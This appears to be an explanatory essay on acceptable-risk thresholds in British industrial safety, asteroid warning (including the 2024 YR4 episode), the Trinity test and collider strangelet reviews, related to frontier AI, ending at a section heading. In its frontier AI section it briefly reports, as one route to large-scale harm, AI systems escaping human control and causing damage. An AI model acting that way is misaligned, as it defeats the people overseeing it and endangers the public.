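# Acceptable risk thresholds in asteroid defence, collider safety and pathogen research, and what they imply for AI

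## What a risk threshold is and what it needs

A risk threshold is a level of estimated risk at which a stated decision changes. Below that level, a project may proceed or no warning is needed, and above it someone has to act. Regulators have long used such thresholds for factories, railways and power stations, where even a very bad accident leaves most of the country unharmed. A few fields have had to consider events that could kill much or all of humanity, including asteroid defence, particle physics, research on dangerous pathogens and, most recently, artificial intelligence. In its simplest form, their problem is whether a project with a one in a million chance of killing everyone may go ahead, and who decides.

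A one in a million risk can seem negligible or unacceptable, depending on whether it is read as one person's chance of dying or as an expected number of deaths, and both readings are arithmetically correct. People run a one in a million chance of dying every year from ordinary things like the electricity supply, and hardly think about it. But about 8 billion people are alive, so a one in a million chance of killing them all comes to 8,000 deaths on average. No regulator would license a factory that was certain to kill 8,000 people.

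### Different kinds of number

There are different kinds of published probability, and treating them all as the same causes much confusion. An imaginary dam above a town of 5,000 people helps to show the differences.

| Term | Meaning | The dam |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | A probability above which someone must warn people or start to prepare | The owner must warn the town if the chance of a breach exceeds 1 in 100,000 a year |
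| Ceiling | A probability above which an activity may not go ahead | The owner may not fill the reservoir if the chance exceeds 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Upper bound | A value that the true probability provably does not exceed | Engineers show that the chance is at most 1 in 20,000 a year |
| Risk estimate | A best judgement of the probability itself | The same engineers think the chance is about 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
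| Expected deaths | The probability multiplied by the number of people the event would kill | 5,000 people × 1 in 1,000,000 = 0.005 deaths a year |

The dam's risk is below the ceiling on either of the engineers' figures, but the owner must warn the town only if the rule uses the upper bound rather than the estimate. The rule must therefore specify which figure to use. A bound is a poor substitute for an estimate because the true value may be far lower, or zero. Multiplying the bound by the population gives 0.25 deaths a year, fifty times the figure in the table. This is the upper bound on average deaths, not the expected number. A risk of 1 in 200,000 requires no warning under this rule, but the alert threshold doesn't establish that the risk is acceptable.

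Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, use "risk threshold" more narrowly, for a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable. Such a limit combines a likelihood and a severity. Where deaths are at stake, regulators usually set several such pairs, since a society may put up with an accident that kills one person far more often than with one that kills a thousand. Plotted on a graph, the pairs form an F-N curve, which shows how often accidents that kill N or more people are allowed to happen.

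### Per year, per event, per project

A probability also needs a unit, such as per year or per launch. A project with a one in a million risk each year has a total risk of about 1 in 10,000 over a century. A rocket with a 1 in 100 chance of failing at each launch has about an 11% chance of at least one failure in a year with twelve launches.

To convert a total probability P over T years into a yearly probability p, start from the chance that nothing happens. Getting through T years means getting through each of them, so (1 − p)^T = 1 − P, which rearranges to

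p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

A house with a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage has an annual flood probability of p = 1 − 0.74^(1/30), or about 1%. Dividing 26% by 30 gives 0.87%, which is too low because some houses flood more than once and the 26% counts each of them only once. For very small probabilities, division is close enough.

The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year and that each year's outcome is independent of the others. Many risks don't fit these assumptions. If all the danger of an experiment falls on a single morning, a yearly figure is only an accounting convention and doesn't show when the danger occurs. A technology that grows more powerful each year may carry most of its risk at the end of the period.

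What counts as one project matters just as much. Ten plants that are each exactly at a risk ceiling together carry about ten times the risk it allows for one. British safety policy partly addresses this by assessing a "single major industrial activity" as a whole, such as every chemical unit that one company controls on one site, or the full length of a pipeline.

### The three-band scheme

That policy comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace risk in Great Britain. HSE published a framework for nuclear power stations in 1988 and extended it to other hazards at work. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sets it out in full. HSE says that it still relies on the framework and that the principles have not changed. In 2025 it was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles.

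The framework sorts risks into three bands. The top band is for unacceptable risks, which HSE rules out whatever the benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. The bottom band is for broadly acceptable risks, which are about the size of those people treat as trivial in daily life, and the regulator doesn't usually ask for further precautions against them. The middle band is for tolerable risks, which society puts up with for the sake of some benefit, provided that the operator assesses them properly, reviews them periodically and keeps them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Koessler and colleagues explain that, in practice, an operator has to keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

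HSE stresses that "tolerable" does not mean "acceptable", and that some people may never agree to have the risk imposed on them.

HSE draws the line between broadly acceptable and tolerable risk at a 1 in 1 million chance of death per year for an individual. The line between tolerable and unacceptable risk is 1 in 1,000 per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. HSE also proposes treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. It describes all of these figures as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense. Individual risks rarely reach the upper limits. In 1999/2000, for example, the death rate in British construction was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers.

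A risk may still need action when its average level is low. Domestic gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in the late 1990s, which is broadly acceptable on the numbers alone. HSE still took firm enforcement action, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and exposing their tenants, many of them young, to a much higher risk than average.

The scheme combines two moral ideas. The top band rests on a right not to be made to bear more than a certain risk, however useful the activity is to others. Below that band, decisions depend on weighing costs against benefits. HSE does not rely only on this weighing, because weighing alone sets no upper limit on risk. It adds that society rejects some hazards because their consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". That remark is directly relevant to the one in a million project, but HSE gives no figure in the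 passage.

The numerical limits come from a particular kind of accident. HSE based its 50-death criterion on Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial installations on the Thames with people living around them. Parliament discussed the reports on the danger, and ministers judged the risk that remained after improvements to be just tolerable. The figure is therefore based on a political judgement about one place. HSE warns that its criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not hold for a burst dam or a crush at a sports ground.

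A deeper reason for caution about stretching these limits is that industrial safety improves because people survive accidents and study them. After an explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in 2005, which injured more than 40 people and cost an estimated £1 billion, HSE directed an inquiry, and industry, unions and regulators then drew up new principles for how company boards should oversee safety. A series of fatal tower crane accidents led to experiments on why the machines failed and then to a revised British standard. The regulator can also check its limits against each year's deaths. With a catastrophe that kills everyone, there would be no yearly deaths to check a limit against beforehand and nobody to hold an inquiry afterwards.

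### Natural and imposed risk

Most modern discussion of whether people accept some risks more readily than others starts with *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), by the American engineer Chauncey Starr. Starr thought society had balanced the benefits of technology against its accidental deaths "by trial, error and subsequent corrective steps", so the accident record should reveal what people were willing to accept. Economists call this the method of revealed preferences. Starr estimated the risk of death and the benefit for a range of activities, sorted them into voluntary and involuntary, and plotted the two groups. The gap between the two curves led to the famous result that the public seems willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.

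The factor of 1,000 has not held up well. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) refitted the curves to Starr's own data by computer. The involuntary curve rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position on the benefit axis was arbitrary. Without it, the slopes of the two fitted curves differed so much that the curves crossed, so there was no constant gap between them. Starr's inputs were also unreliable. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much national income would be lost without it, but an equally reasonable method gave about $100. A more basic objection is that accident records show the risks people actually ran, which they may have badly misjudged when they took them.

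Otway and Cohen called any numerical ratio speculative, though they agreed that control and the chance to opt out are important to which risks people will accept. HSE concluded similarly from later research that people are generally far less tolerant of risks that others impose on them and that they can do little about. Its own limits are ten times higher for workers than for the public. That isn't quite Starr's distinction, since many workers have little choice of job, but it shows that a regulator can accept the direction of Starr's finding without adopting a ratio nearly as large.

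Some involuntary risks are created by people and others are not. Nobody chooses to live under the threat of an asteroid or beside a badly run chemical plant, but the plant has an owner who profits from it and could shut it down. The plant is an imposed risk, meaning one that some people create for others who have not agreed to it. British law makes those who create such a risk at work responsible for protecting the people exposed to it. Nobody can be held responsible for the danger from an asteroid, only for the defence against it, and the practical question is how much to spend on that defence.

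This affects how far one can rely on background risk, the yearly probability of a comparable catastrophe from natural causes. Background risk is useful for comparison, and HSE values F-N curves partly because they set man-made accidents beside natural disasters "with which society has to live". But it is a much weaker reason to permit a project, because a project exactly as dangerous as nature doubles the danger, and somebody chose to add that risk. A risk to all of humanity is also imposed on nearly everyone it affects, because nobody can move out of range.

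### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Koessler and colleagues describe three main routes to large-scale harm: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help for terrorists who want biological weapons, and AI systems that escape human control and cause damage on their own. In 2024 they considered the last more speculative. Many attacks of the first two kinds would fall well short of a global catastrophe, and the concern is about the worst cases, such as an engineered pandemic. Much of the risk may depend on a small number of company decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. This makes thresholds seem applicable, because someone can still say no at those points. The science is less settled than in the older fields. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*,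 find a marked lack of stable scientific consensus, which they attribute to the speed of technological change.

### Four questions to ask of any threshold

Before applying one field's risk threshold to another, it helps to ask what decision the threshold governs, what evidence goes into it, who set it, and what happens when a risk crosses it.

A risk threshold can depend on the decision being made, even when the danger is the same. HSE uses one set of criteria for an existing chemical plant next to a housing estate and another for a proposal to build new houses beside the plant. Refusing permission for new houses costs relatively little, whereas making an existing site safer can be very expensive.

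Evidence may be accident records, model calculations or expert judgement. These deserve different degrees of trust, but a probability written as "1 in 10,000" looks the same whichever of them produced it.

Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate choice to set the level, although they encourage AI companies to experiment with thresholds of their own. In the standard process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation fixes its criteria at the planning stage, before it analyses the risk. A company that waits for the result has a strong incentive to judge it acceptable. Fixing the level early stops the company from adjusting the level to fit the result, but it also gives the company a stronger motive to produce a low estimate, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge.

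The consequence of crossing a threshold can be milder than a ban. A company might have to run further tests, or notify its board or a regulator with the power to veto the project. In the simplest version, the company adds whatever safeguards it chooses, estimates the risk again, and goes ahead once the new estimate is below the threshold.

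## Asteroid defence: the probabilities that trigger warnings and missions

Asteroid defence involves searching for asteroids and comets that might hit the Earth, and planning how to deflect them or move people out of the way. Because the hazard is natural, no one in the field has had to decide whether to permit it. The field's published probability thresholds, the best known of which is a 1% chance of impact, determine when astronomers must warn governments and when space agencies should start planning a mission.

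### From observations to a probability

Astronomers estimate an asteroid's orbit from its measured positions against the stars. Each measurement has a small error, so many slightly different orbits fit the same observations. Software projects these orbits forward to the date of a close approach. The impact probability is the share of them that hit the Earth, with more weight given to the orbits that fit the observations best. It reflects astronomers' uncertainty about the orbit, since the asteroid itself is on a single path that either hits or misses.

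By the date of the approach, the possible positions usually form a long, thin region strung out along the orbit. A simplified calculation treats the region as a line with a bell-curve distribution. If the best-fitting path passes at a distance d from the Earth's centre, the standard deviation is σ and the Earth is a target of width W, then

p ≈ W / (σ√(2π)) × e^(−d² / 2σ²)

The first factor is roughly the share of the region that the Earth covers, and the second shrinks as the Earth gets further from the middle.

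Asteroid 2024 YR4 is a good test. For a few weeks in early 2025, it seemed to have a real chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. For this asteroid, W is about 16,700 km, which is wider than the Earth because gravity pulls in objects that would otherwise narrowly miss. The distances and uncertainties below come from orbits NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) computed at the time.

| Date (2025) | Distance d | Standard deviation σ | Simplified formula | NASA's figure |
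|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 7,000 km | 535,000 km | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 18 February | 123,000 km | 153,000 km | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 199,000 km | 126,000 km | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Between the first two dates, the probability of impact more than doubled even though the best-fitting path moved away from the Earth, because the region shrank to less than a third of its former length with the Earth still inside it. On the day of the peak, the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) told the public that such a rise was an expected result of better data, and that the probability would quickly drop to zero once the Earth lay outside the region. Astronomers now expect the asteroid to pass about 278,000 km from the Earth. At that distance, with a standard deviation of 50,000 km, the formula gives a probability of less than one in ten million.

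For a path at a fixed distance, the probability peaks at about 0.24 × W / d, when σ equals d. An asteroid that will miss by 10 million km therefore peaks at about 0.04%, and few people hear of it. An asteroid like 2024 YR4 generally has to be on course to pass within about 400,000 km, roughly the distance of the Moon, to reach 1%, so a rise to that level is rare even though some rise is normal.

These risk estimates are better founded than most, because the physics of orbits is well understood and new observations test each estimate within days. But Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, warned that a computed probability could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, though usually by much less, mainly because astronomers don't know precisely how large the errors in their observations are. On 18 February 2025, the three centres that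 track such risks put the chance of 2024 YR4 hitting Earth at 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%.

### The Torino and Palermo scales

Astronomers use two scales to put such probabilities in context. The Torino scale, which the International Astronomical Union adopted in 1999, is for the public. It combines the chance of a collision and the energy of the impact into a whole number from 0 to 10. NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies (CNEOS) publishes the wording for each level.

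| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No hazard, or an object too small to do damage |
| 1 | A routine discovery, with a collision extremely unlikely |
| 2 | A somewhat close pass, with a collision very unlikely |
| 3 | A chance of 1% or more of localised destruction |
| 4 | A chance of 1% or more of regional devastation |
| 5–7 | A serious but uncertain threat of regional devastation (5) or global catastrophe (6 and 7) |
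| 8–10 | A certain collision with local (8), regional (9) or global (10) effects |

The highest level any asteroid has reached is 4, assigned to Apophis, which is about 335 metres across and whose chance of hitting the Earth was briefly put at 2.7% in late 2004. The next year astronomers softened the scale's wording, changing the description of levels 2 to 4 from "meriting concern" to "meriting attention by astronomers" (Rayl, 2005). The calculations behind the levels stayed the same. Donald Yeomans, who managed NASA's near-Earth object group, said in Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised* that the old wording had hurt the programme's credibility because the public saw NASA predict an impact one day and withdraw it the next.

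The Torino scale takes no account of time, so an impact 90 days away scores the same as one 90 years away. Chesley and colleagues wanted something finer for specialists deciding which asteroids to observe first. Their Palermo scale compares an asteroid with the background risk:

PS = log10(p / (f × T))

Here p is the impact probability, T is the number of years until the possible impact, and f is the yearly rate of impacts with at least the same energy. A value of 0 means that the asteroid is as likely to strike as some random object of its size or larger is in the meantime. A value of −2 means it is a hundredth as likely, and +2 a hundred times as likely. For the background rate, Chesley and colleagues adopted

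f = 0.03 × E^(−4/5) per year

with the energy E in megatons of TNT.

The PS value for 2024 YR4 at its peak can be recalculated from NASA's risk table, which R&D World reproduced. The table gave an approach speed of 13.26 km/s, which the Earth's gravity raises to √(13.26² + 11.18²), or about 17 km/s, at impact. At that speed, NASA's assumed diameter of 55 metres and density of 2.6 grams per cubic centimetre give an energy of about 8 megatons. So f is 0.03 × 8^(−0.8), or 0.0057 a year, which is about one impact every 175 years. From 18 February 2025 to 22 December 2032 is 7.84 years, so f × T is 0.045. With p at 0.031, PS = log10(0.031 / 0.045), or about −0.16. NASA listed −0.18, a difference small enough to come from rounding and the assumed mass. By this measure, the most threatening asteroid in twenty years was only about two-thirds as likely to strike as an unknown object of the same size.

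That comparison depends heavily on f, and f looks badly out of date for small asteroids. *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025), a briefing to asteroid specialists by the JPL analyst who computed the orbit, gives an average interval of about 5,000 years between impacts of this size. At that rate the Palermo value becomes +1.3, which means the asteroid's chance of striking was about twenty times the background chance. The older formula for f follows work from 1994 that relied largely on counts of craters on the Moon. An outdated f does little harm when astronomers use the scale for its intended purpose of ranking similar asteroids, but it matters a good deal when someone quotes a Palermo value to show that a danger is smaller than the natural background.

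### What happens at 1% and at 10%

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links observatories and institutions that find and track asteroids. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies to work out how to deflect one. Both grew out of United Nations recommendations. IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017), written for a UN committee, sets out their criteria.

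| Action | Probability of impact | Size | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Above 1% | Above 10 m | No limit |
| Authorities begin planning on the ground | Above 10% | Above 20 m | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG begins planning mission options | Above 1% | Above 50 m | Within 50 years |

The size limits are based on the damage an asteroid could do. Most objects wider than 10 metres can affect the ground. The 20-metre limit is a response to the 2013 explosion of an asteroid of about that size over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, which injured more than 1,500 people. Astronomers often know only how bright an asteroid is, so each limit is also expressed as a brightness. The groups were deliberately cautious about the 50-metre limit. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* assumes a very dark surface, and a dark asteroid has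 to be larger than a pale one to look equally bright.

The reasons for 1% are much looser. IAWN and SMPAG call the threshold a compromise between being too alarmist and warning too late, and a figure that "individuals and governments can comprehend". They add that such probabilities are rare and that an alert shows the network is working. The threshold is not based on any calculation of costs or deaths, and the same reasons would support 0.5% or 2% about as well.

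Planning for a space mission starts at a lower impact probability than planning on the ground because a mission can need decades of lead time. Its first stage might be a spacecraft that puts a radio transponder on the asteroid to track it better. Emergency planners benefit less from starting early because they need to know which places are at risk, and the corridor of possible impact points becomes useful to them only once the orbit is better known.

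If the probabilities are accurate, about 99 of every 100 asteroids that trigger a warning at 1% will miss. Farnocchia used this ratio to calculate that an asteroid should reach 1% about once in 50 years, given one impact of this size every 5,000 years and about a hundred warnings for each impact.

### 2024 YR4: the first real warning

Before January 2025, IAWN had sent this kind of warning only in exercises. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination* (Borzych, 2025) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Borzych, a US Air Force colonel on assignment to NASA, interviewed 36 specialists and reviewed about 900 emails. The review is strong evidence of who knew what and when, but weaker evidence of whether NASA handled the matter well, because NASA commissioned it.

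A NASA-funded telescope in Chile found the asteroid on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach. The first estimates put the chance of impact in 2032 at about 0.05%. Radar could have settled the orbit almost at once. The Goldstone radar in California could have observed the asteroid until about 29 December, but its operators didn't yet know that it mattered. The much larger Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico had collapsed in 2020. According to Lance Benner, a radar specialist at JPL, Arecibo would probably have removed the asteroid from the risk list early on. Its loss is therefore part of the reason the estimate later reached 3.1%.

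By 21 January NASA's estimate of the impact probability was about 0.5%, ESA's was 0.99% and that of NEODyS, an independent centre in Italy, was 0.89%. The three centres compared data and methods over the next two days. Farnocchia reports that they agreed to accept small differences but to cross 1% at the same time. This avoided the confusion of one agency issuing a warning while another stayed silent. It also shows that people had some control over when the warning was issued, even though the threshold looks automatic.

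| Date (2025) | NASA's estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | 0.5% | NASA's planetary defence office tells the head of planetary science that the figure may reach 1% |
| 27 January | 1.2% | All three centres cross 1%, and the asteroid goes from level 1 to level 3 on the Torino scale |
| 28 January | 1.2% | NASA formally notifies its acting administrator, the federal emergency agency, the White House science office, the Space Force and the State Department |
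| 29 January | 1.3% | NASA posts a public notice, and IAWN notifies SMPAG and the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs |
| 30 January | 1.3% | The UN office informs member states |
| 18 February | 3.1% | The estimate peaks |
| 20 February | 0.28% | The estimate falls below the notice threshold |
| 24 February | 0.004% | NASA and IAWN send closing notices |

IAWN's first notice, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), estimated the asteroid's size at 40 to 90 metres and warned of blast damage up to 50 km away. It also told governments that the probability of impact could climb to "a couple tens of percent" by April, though it would more likely drop back below 1%. This was good practice, because it prepared readers for a rise that would otherwise have looked like a worsening danger. The peak probability was the highest NASA had recorded for an object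 of that size or larger, according to its *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). IAWN's closing notice, *Final Notification* (2025), put the remaining chance at 1 in 26,000.

The three centres published the probabilities on their websites throughout, but officials held back other information. Borzych records that NASA decided not to publicise its early work on deflection or likely damage, and made few public statements at first for fear of overdramatising something that would probably go away. IAWN's notice named the regions at risk, from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia. NASA did not want to publish a precise corridor, and one of its senior officials asked outside groups not to publish one either. An amateur posted a fairly accurate corridor anyway, and a newspaper then redrew it to include several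 countries that had never been on it.

The most serious omission concerned deflection. Patrick Michel, who leads ESA's Hera asteroid mission, told *Scientific American* for its article *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses* that a deflection was feasible but would have left no room for error. "This is effectively something we didn't really say to the public," he said, because the specialists were fairly sure the risk would go away. It did, but people in Lagos or Mumbai, both in the possible impact corridor, might have wanted to know how difficult a deflection would be.

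The asteroid met all three criteria for planning a mission: it was probably wider than 50 metres, its chance of impact was above 1%, and the possible impact was less than eight years away. On 5 February SMPAG nevertheless decided that it was too early to recommend specific missions. It planned to reconsider around the end of April, or sooner if the threat grew. NASA's planetary defence office agreed, reasoning that the criteria were guidance and that waiting would lose little time. Individual teams studied possible missions informally, but formal planning never began.

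Waiting did no harm in the end, but it was risky. After April or May the asteroid would be too faint to follow until 2028, and it might have faded from view while the chance of impact was still sizeable. Simulations at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory suggested that one spacecraft could deflect a 90-metre asteroid by hitting it ten years before the predicted impact, but in 2025 fewer than eight years were left. NASA's Brent Barbee later studied a mission that would launch in December 2025 to scout the asteroid and perhaps deflect it, and concluded that current technology does not allow such a fast response.

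The range of possible positions narrowed to exclude the Earth but still included the Moon, so the chance of a lunar impact on the same day rose from 0.8% in mid-February to 4.3% by June 2025. That was higher than the chance of an Earth impact had ever been, but it triggered no formal warning because, as Borzych notes, neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defence office is instructed to monitor lunar impacts. The James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid again on 18 and 26 February 2026. The Asteroid News' *JWST Observations Rule Out Lunar Impact by 2024 YR4* (2026) reports that NASA announced on 5 March that the asteroid will pass about 21,200 km from the Moon.

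### Asteroids that nobody has found

A warning threshold works only for asteroids that someone has seen. Through September 2026, every asteroid that astronomers had correctly predicted would hit the Earth was less than 10 metres across, and they had found each one only hours before impact. IAWN has never issued a warning for an asteroid that then hit the Earth.

Survey goals deal with this gap. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 km, which are large enough to do damage worldwide, and astronomers passed that mark in about 2011. In 2003 a NASA team under Grant Stokes of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory calculated expected losses to judge whether looking for smaller asteroids was worth the money. For each size of asteroid, the team multiplied the yearly chance of an impact by the harm it would do, and added up the results. It then compared the reduction in expected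 losses from a survey with the cost of the telescopes.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that an impact of a certain size happens once in 10,000 years and kills a million people on average. Expected deaths are then 100 a year. A survey that finds 90% of these asteroids reduces that to 10 a year, because nearly all the asteroids it finds are harmless and the few dangerous ones are found early enough to deflect. If a government will spend $2 million to prevent one death, the survey is worth up to $180 million a year. The benefit comes entirely from knowing which asteroids to deflect, so it disappears if nobody can or will deflect them.

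Stokes's team concluded that a search for smaller asteroids was worth its cost, and recommended finding 90% of the potentially hazardous ones wider than 140 metres. Congress wrote a similar goal into law in 2005. NASA's main instrument for reaching it is NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope due for launch no earlier than September 2027. According to SMPAG's *Summary of the 17th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group*, the telescope is meant to find 65% of the undiscovered hazardous asteroids wider than 140 metres in five years, with a goal of 90% in ten years.

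Even complete success would leave out asteroids like 2024 YR4, which is about 60 metres wide. Scientific American reports that 16,000 near-Earth asteroids of roughly that size are known and some 215,000 are still to be found, so about 93% are unknown. If asteroids of this size hit the Earth once every 5,000 years on average, the chance that an unknown one would hit between February 2025 and December 2032 was about 0.15%. That was nearly forty times the chance of 2024 YR4 hitting in the same period, as estimated on the day of the all-clear.

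Better telescopes will reduce this hidden risk but lead to more warnings. NEO Surveyor and the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile should together find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as astronomers find now. The specialists Borzych interviewed expected anything from several Torino level 1 events a year to one a month, though the same telescopes may also help astronomers quickly rule out impacts by many of these asteroids. A threshold that suited one warning in a generation may need revising if warnings become routine, even though the danger from asteroids will not have increased.

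### Impacts large enough to threaten humanity

The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago was about 10 km across. At a typical speed of 20 km/s and the density NASA assumes, an asteroid that size would release about 65 million megatons of energy. For that energy, the Palermo formula gives a background rate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ a year, or roughly one impact in 60 million years.

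That rate could easily be wrong by a factor of several. It comes from one simple curve applied to impacts whose energies differ by a factor of many millions, and the curve seems to overestimate the number of impacts by 60-metre asteroids by a factor of nearly thirty. There is no particular reason to expect an equally large error for the largest asteroids, but the geological record has too few examples to check their rate closely. CNEOS says only that impacts capable of a global climatic catastrophe occur once per 100,000 years or less often, a category that includes objects far smaller than 10 km.

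The background rate is also a long-run average, not an estimate of the present danger. Chesley and colleagues left survey results out of it because they wanted a fixed standard of comparison, and the risk from undiscovered asteroids falls with every discovery. Astronomers have found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids as large as 10 km, and none of those found is on course to hit the Earth this century. Most of the remaining risk comes from comets, which can arrive from the outer solar system with little notice. The risk that humanity currently lives with is therefore probably lower than 1 in 60 million.

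Nobody knows whether such an impact would kill everyone. The one 66 million years ago wiped out about three-quarters of species, but mammals, birds and crocodiles survived. Humans live on every continent and can store food, but nearly all of them depend on harvests that would fail if dust and soot blocked the sun for a year or more. CNEOS says an impact at the top of the Torino scale "may threaten the future of civilization", which is much less severe than extinction. If one such impact in ten would end humanity, asteroids would cause extinction at a rate of about 1 in 600 million a year, but the one in ten is a guess. Some writers have nonetheless argued that a man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the asteroid risk. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has used the asteroid rate as a yardstick for AI.

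### What kind of number 1% is

The 1% figure is the alert threshold at which IAWN sends a notice and SMPAG starts considering missions. It is set low because an unnecessary notice does little harm, while a late one could lead to the destruction of a city. Below 1%, astronomers continue observing the asteroid as before.

IAWN's 1% warning threshold would be very lax as a limit on man-made risk. For 2024 YR4, a 1% chance of impact over the eight years to 2032 is about 1 in 800 a year. HSE's proposed limit for an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people is 1 in 5,000 a year, so a factory that exposed a town to the same risk would exceed the limit about sixfold. Nobody would approve a mining company's plan to steer an asteroid past the Earth with a 0.9% chance of hitting a city just because the probability was below IAWN's threshold. IAWN uses the same 1% for a 10-metre rock that might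 break windows and a 10 km asteroid that might kill billions. That is tolerable in a rule about when to send a warning, but a limit on risk would have to vary with the death toll, as an F-N curve does.

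## The first atomic test and the collider safety reviews

The best-known numerical limit on a man-made risk to everyone comes from the project to build the first atomic bomb. Some of its physicists worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. Fusion needs enormous heat, which a bomb would supply. If the fusing nitrogen then heated the surrounding air enough for its nitrogen to fuse too, the reaction would spread around the world.

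Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller of the Los Alamos laboratory set out the case against this in a report dated 1946, a year after the first test, code-named Trinity. They compared how fast a region of very hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose it as radiation. The losses were always larger, so the fire would go out. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2002), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds the argument convincing because it uses well-established physics. But he notes that they left open a "distant probability" of the burning spreading in some more complicated way, and wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. Their report gives no probability of a catastrophe and no way to calculate one.

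The number comes from Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported in the *American Weekly* that Compton had decided not to go ahead if the chance of a global catastrophe was more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The calculated chance is suspiciously close to the limit Compton had set.

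In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, about the figure. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe thought the conditions for a runaway fire could not plausibly arise, so it made no sense to speak of a probability. This is a second-hand recollection from 55 years later, but the 1946 report gives no probability either, which supports it. Kent still takes the ceiling seriously as evidence of Compton's attitude. Compton never corrected Buck's article, so he presumably did think that a real risk of about three in a million was on the borderline of what the war effort could justify.

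Some press reports in 2025 gave the limit as one in three million, which is nine times stricter than the three in a million Buck reported. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so Buck's figure means about 7,000 expected deaths, and the press figure means fewer than 800. The difference still matters because a proposed measure of AI risk, the "Compton constant", is named after the story.

### How a collider might destroy the Earth

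In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). The machine sends gold nuclei in opposite directions around a 2.4-mile ring, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). It collides them to recreate the matter that existed just after the Big Bang.

That July, Scientific American printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, who asked whether RHIC might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but called it a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that a collision might make a strangelet. He said a disaster was not plausible, but newspapers took up the question, and Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. The law professor Eric Johnson tells this story in detail in *The Black Hole Case* (2009).

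Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. Strange matter would also contain a third kind, the strange quark, and some theorists think it could be more stable than ordinary matter. A strangelet is a small lump of it. For one to destroy the Earth, Kent explains, five things would have to be true:

1. Stable strange matter exists.
2. Strangelets with a negative electric charge can be stable.
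3. RHIC's collisions can make a negative strangelet that lasts long enough to do harm.
4. The strangelet survives the impacts that slow it down in the surrounding material.
5. It then absorbs nuclei and grows without limit.

In the final version of the Brookhaven review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues list four conditions instead, because they count the stability of very small strangelets separately and leave out Kent's last two steps.

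The danger from a strangelet depends on its charge. Nuclei are positive, so a positive strangelet would repel them, gather a cloud of electrons and stay harmlessly in the material where it landed. A negative one would attract and absorb a nucleus. That would make it positive briefly, until it captured enough electrons to become negative again and attract the next nucleus. Repeated, this process would eventually turn the Earth into a ball of strange matter about 100 metres in radius.

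Physicists had good reasons to doubt the first three steps. Vigorous searches had found no strange matter, and theory suggested that it would have a positive charge and that small lumps would fall apart. RHIC also seemed a poor place to make strangelets, because they are cold objects and its collisions are about ten times too hot. In one model that Jaffe and colleagues used, a typical strangelet would appear once in 10⁴³ collisions, even at the lower energies that favour it, while RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. That strangelet would also have a positive charge, which would make it harmless. But Kent thinks that if the first three steps were true, the last two would be plausible as well.

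### The argument from nature

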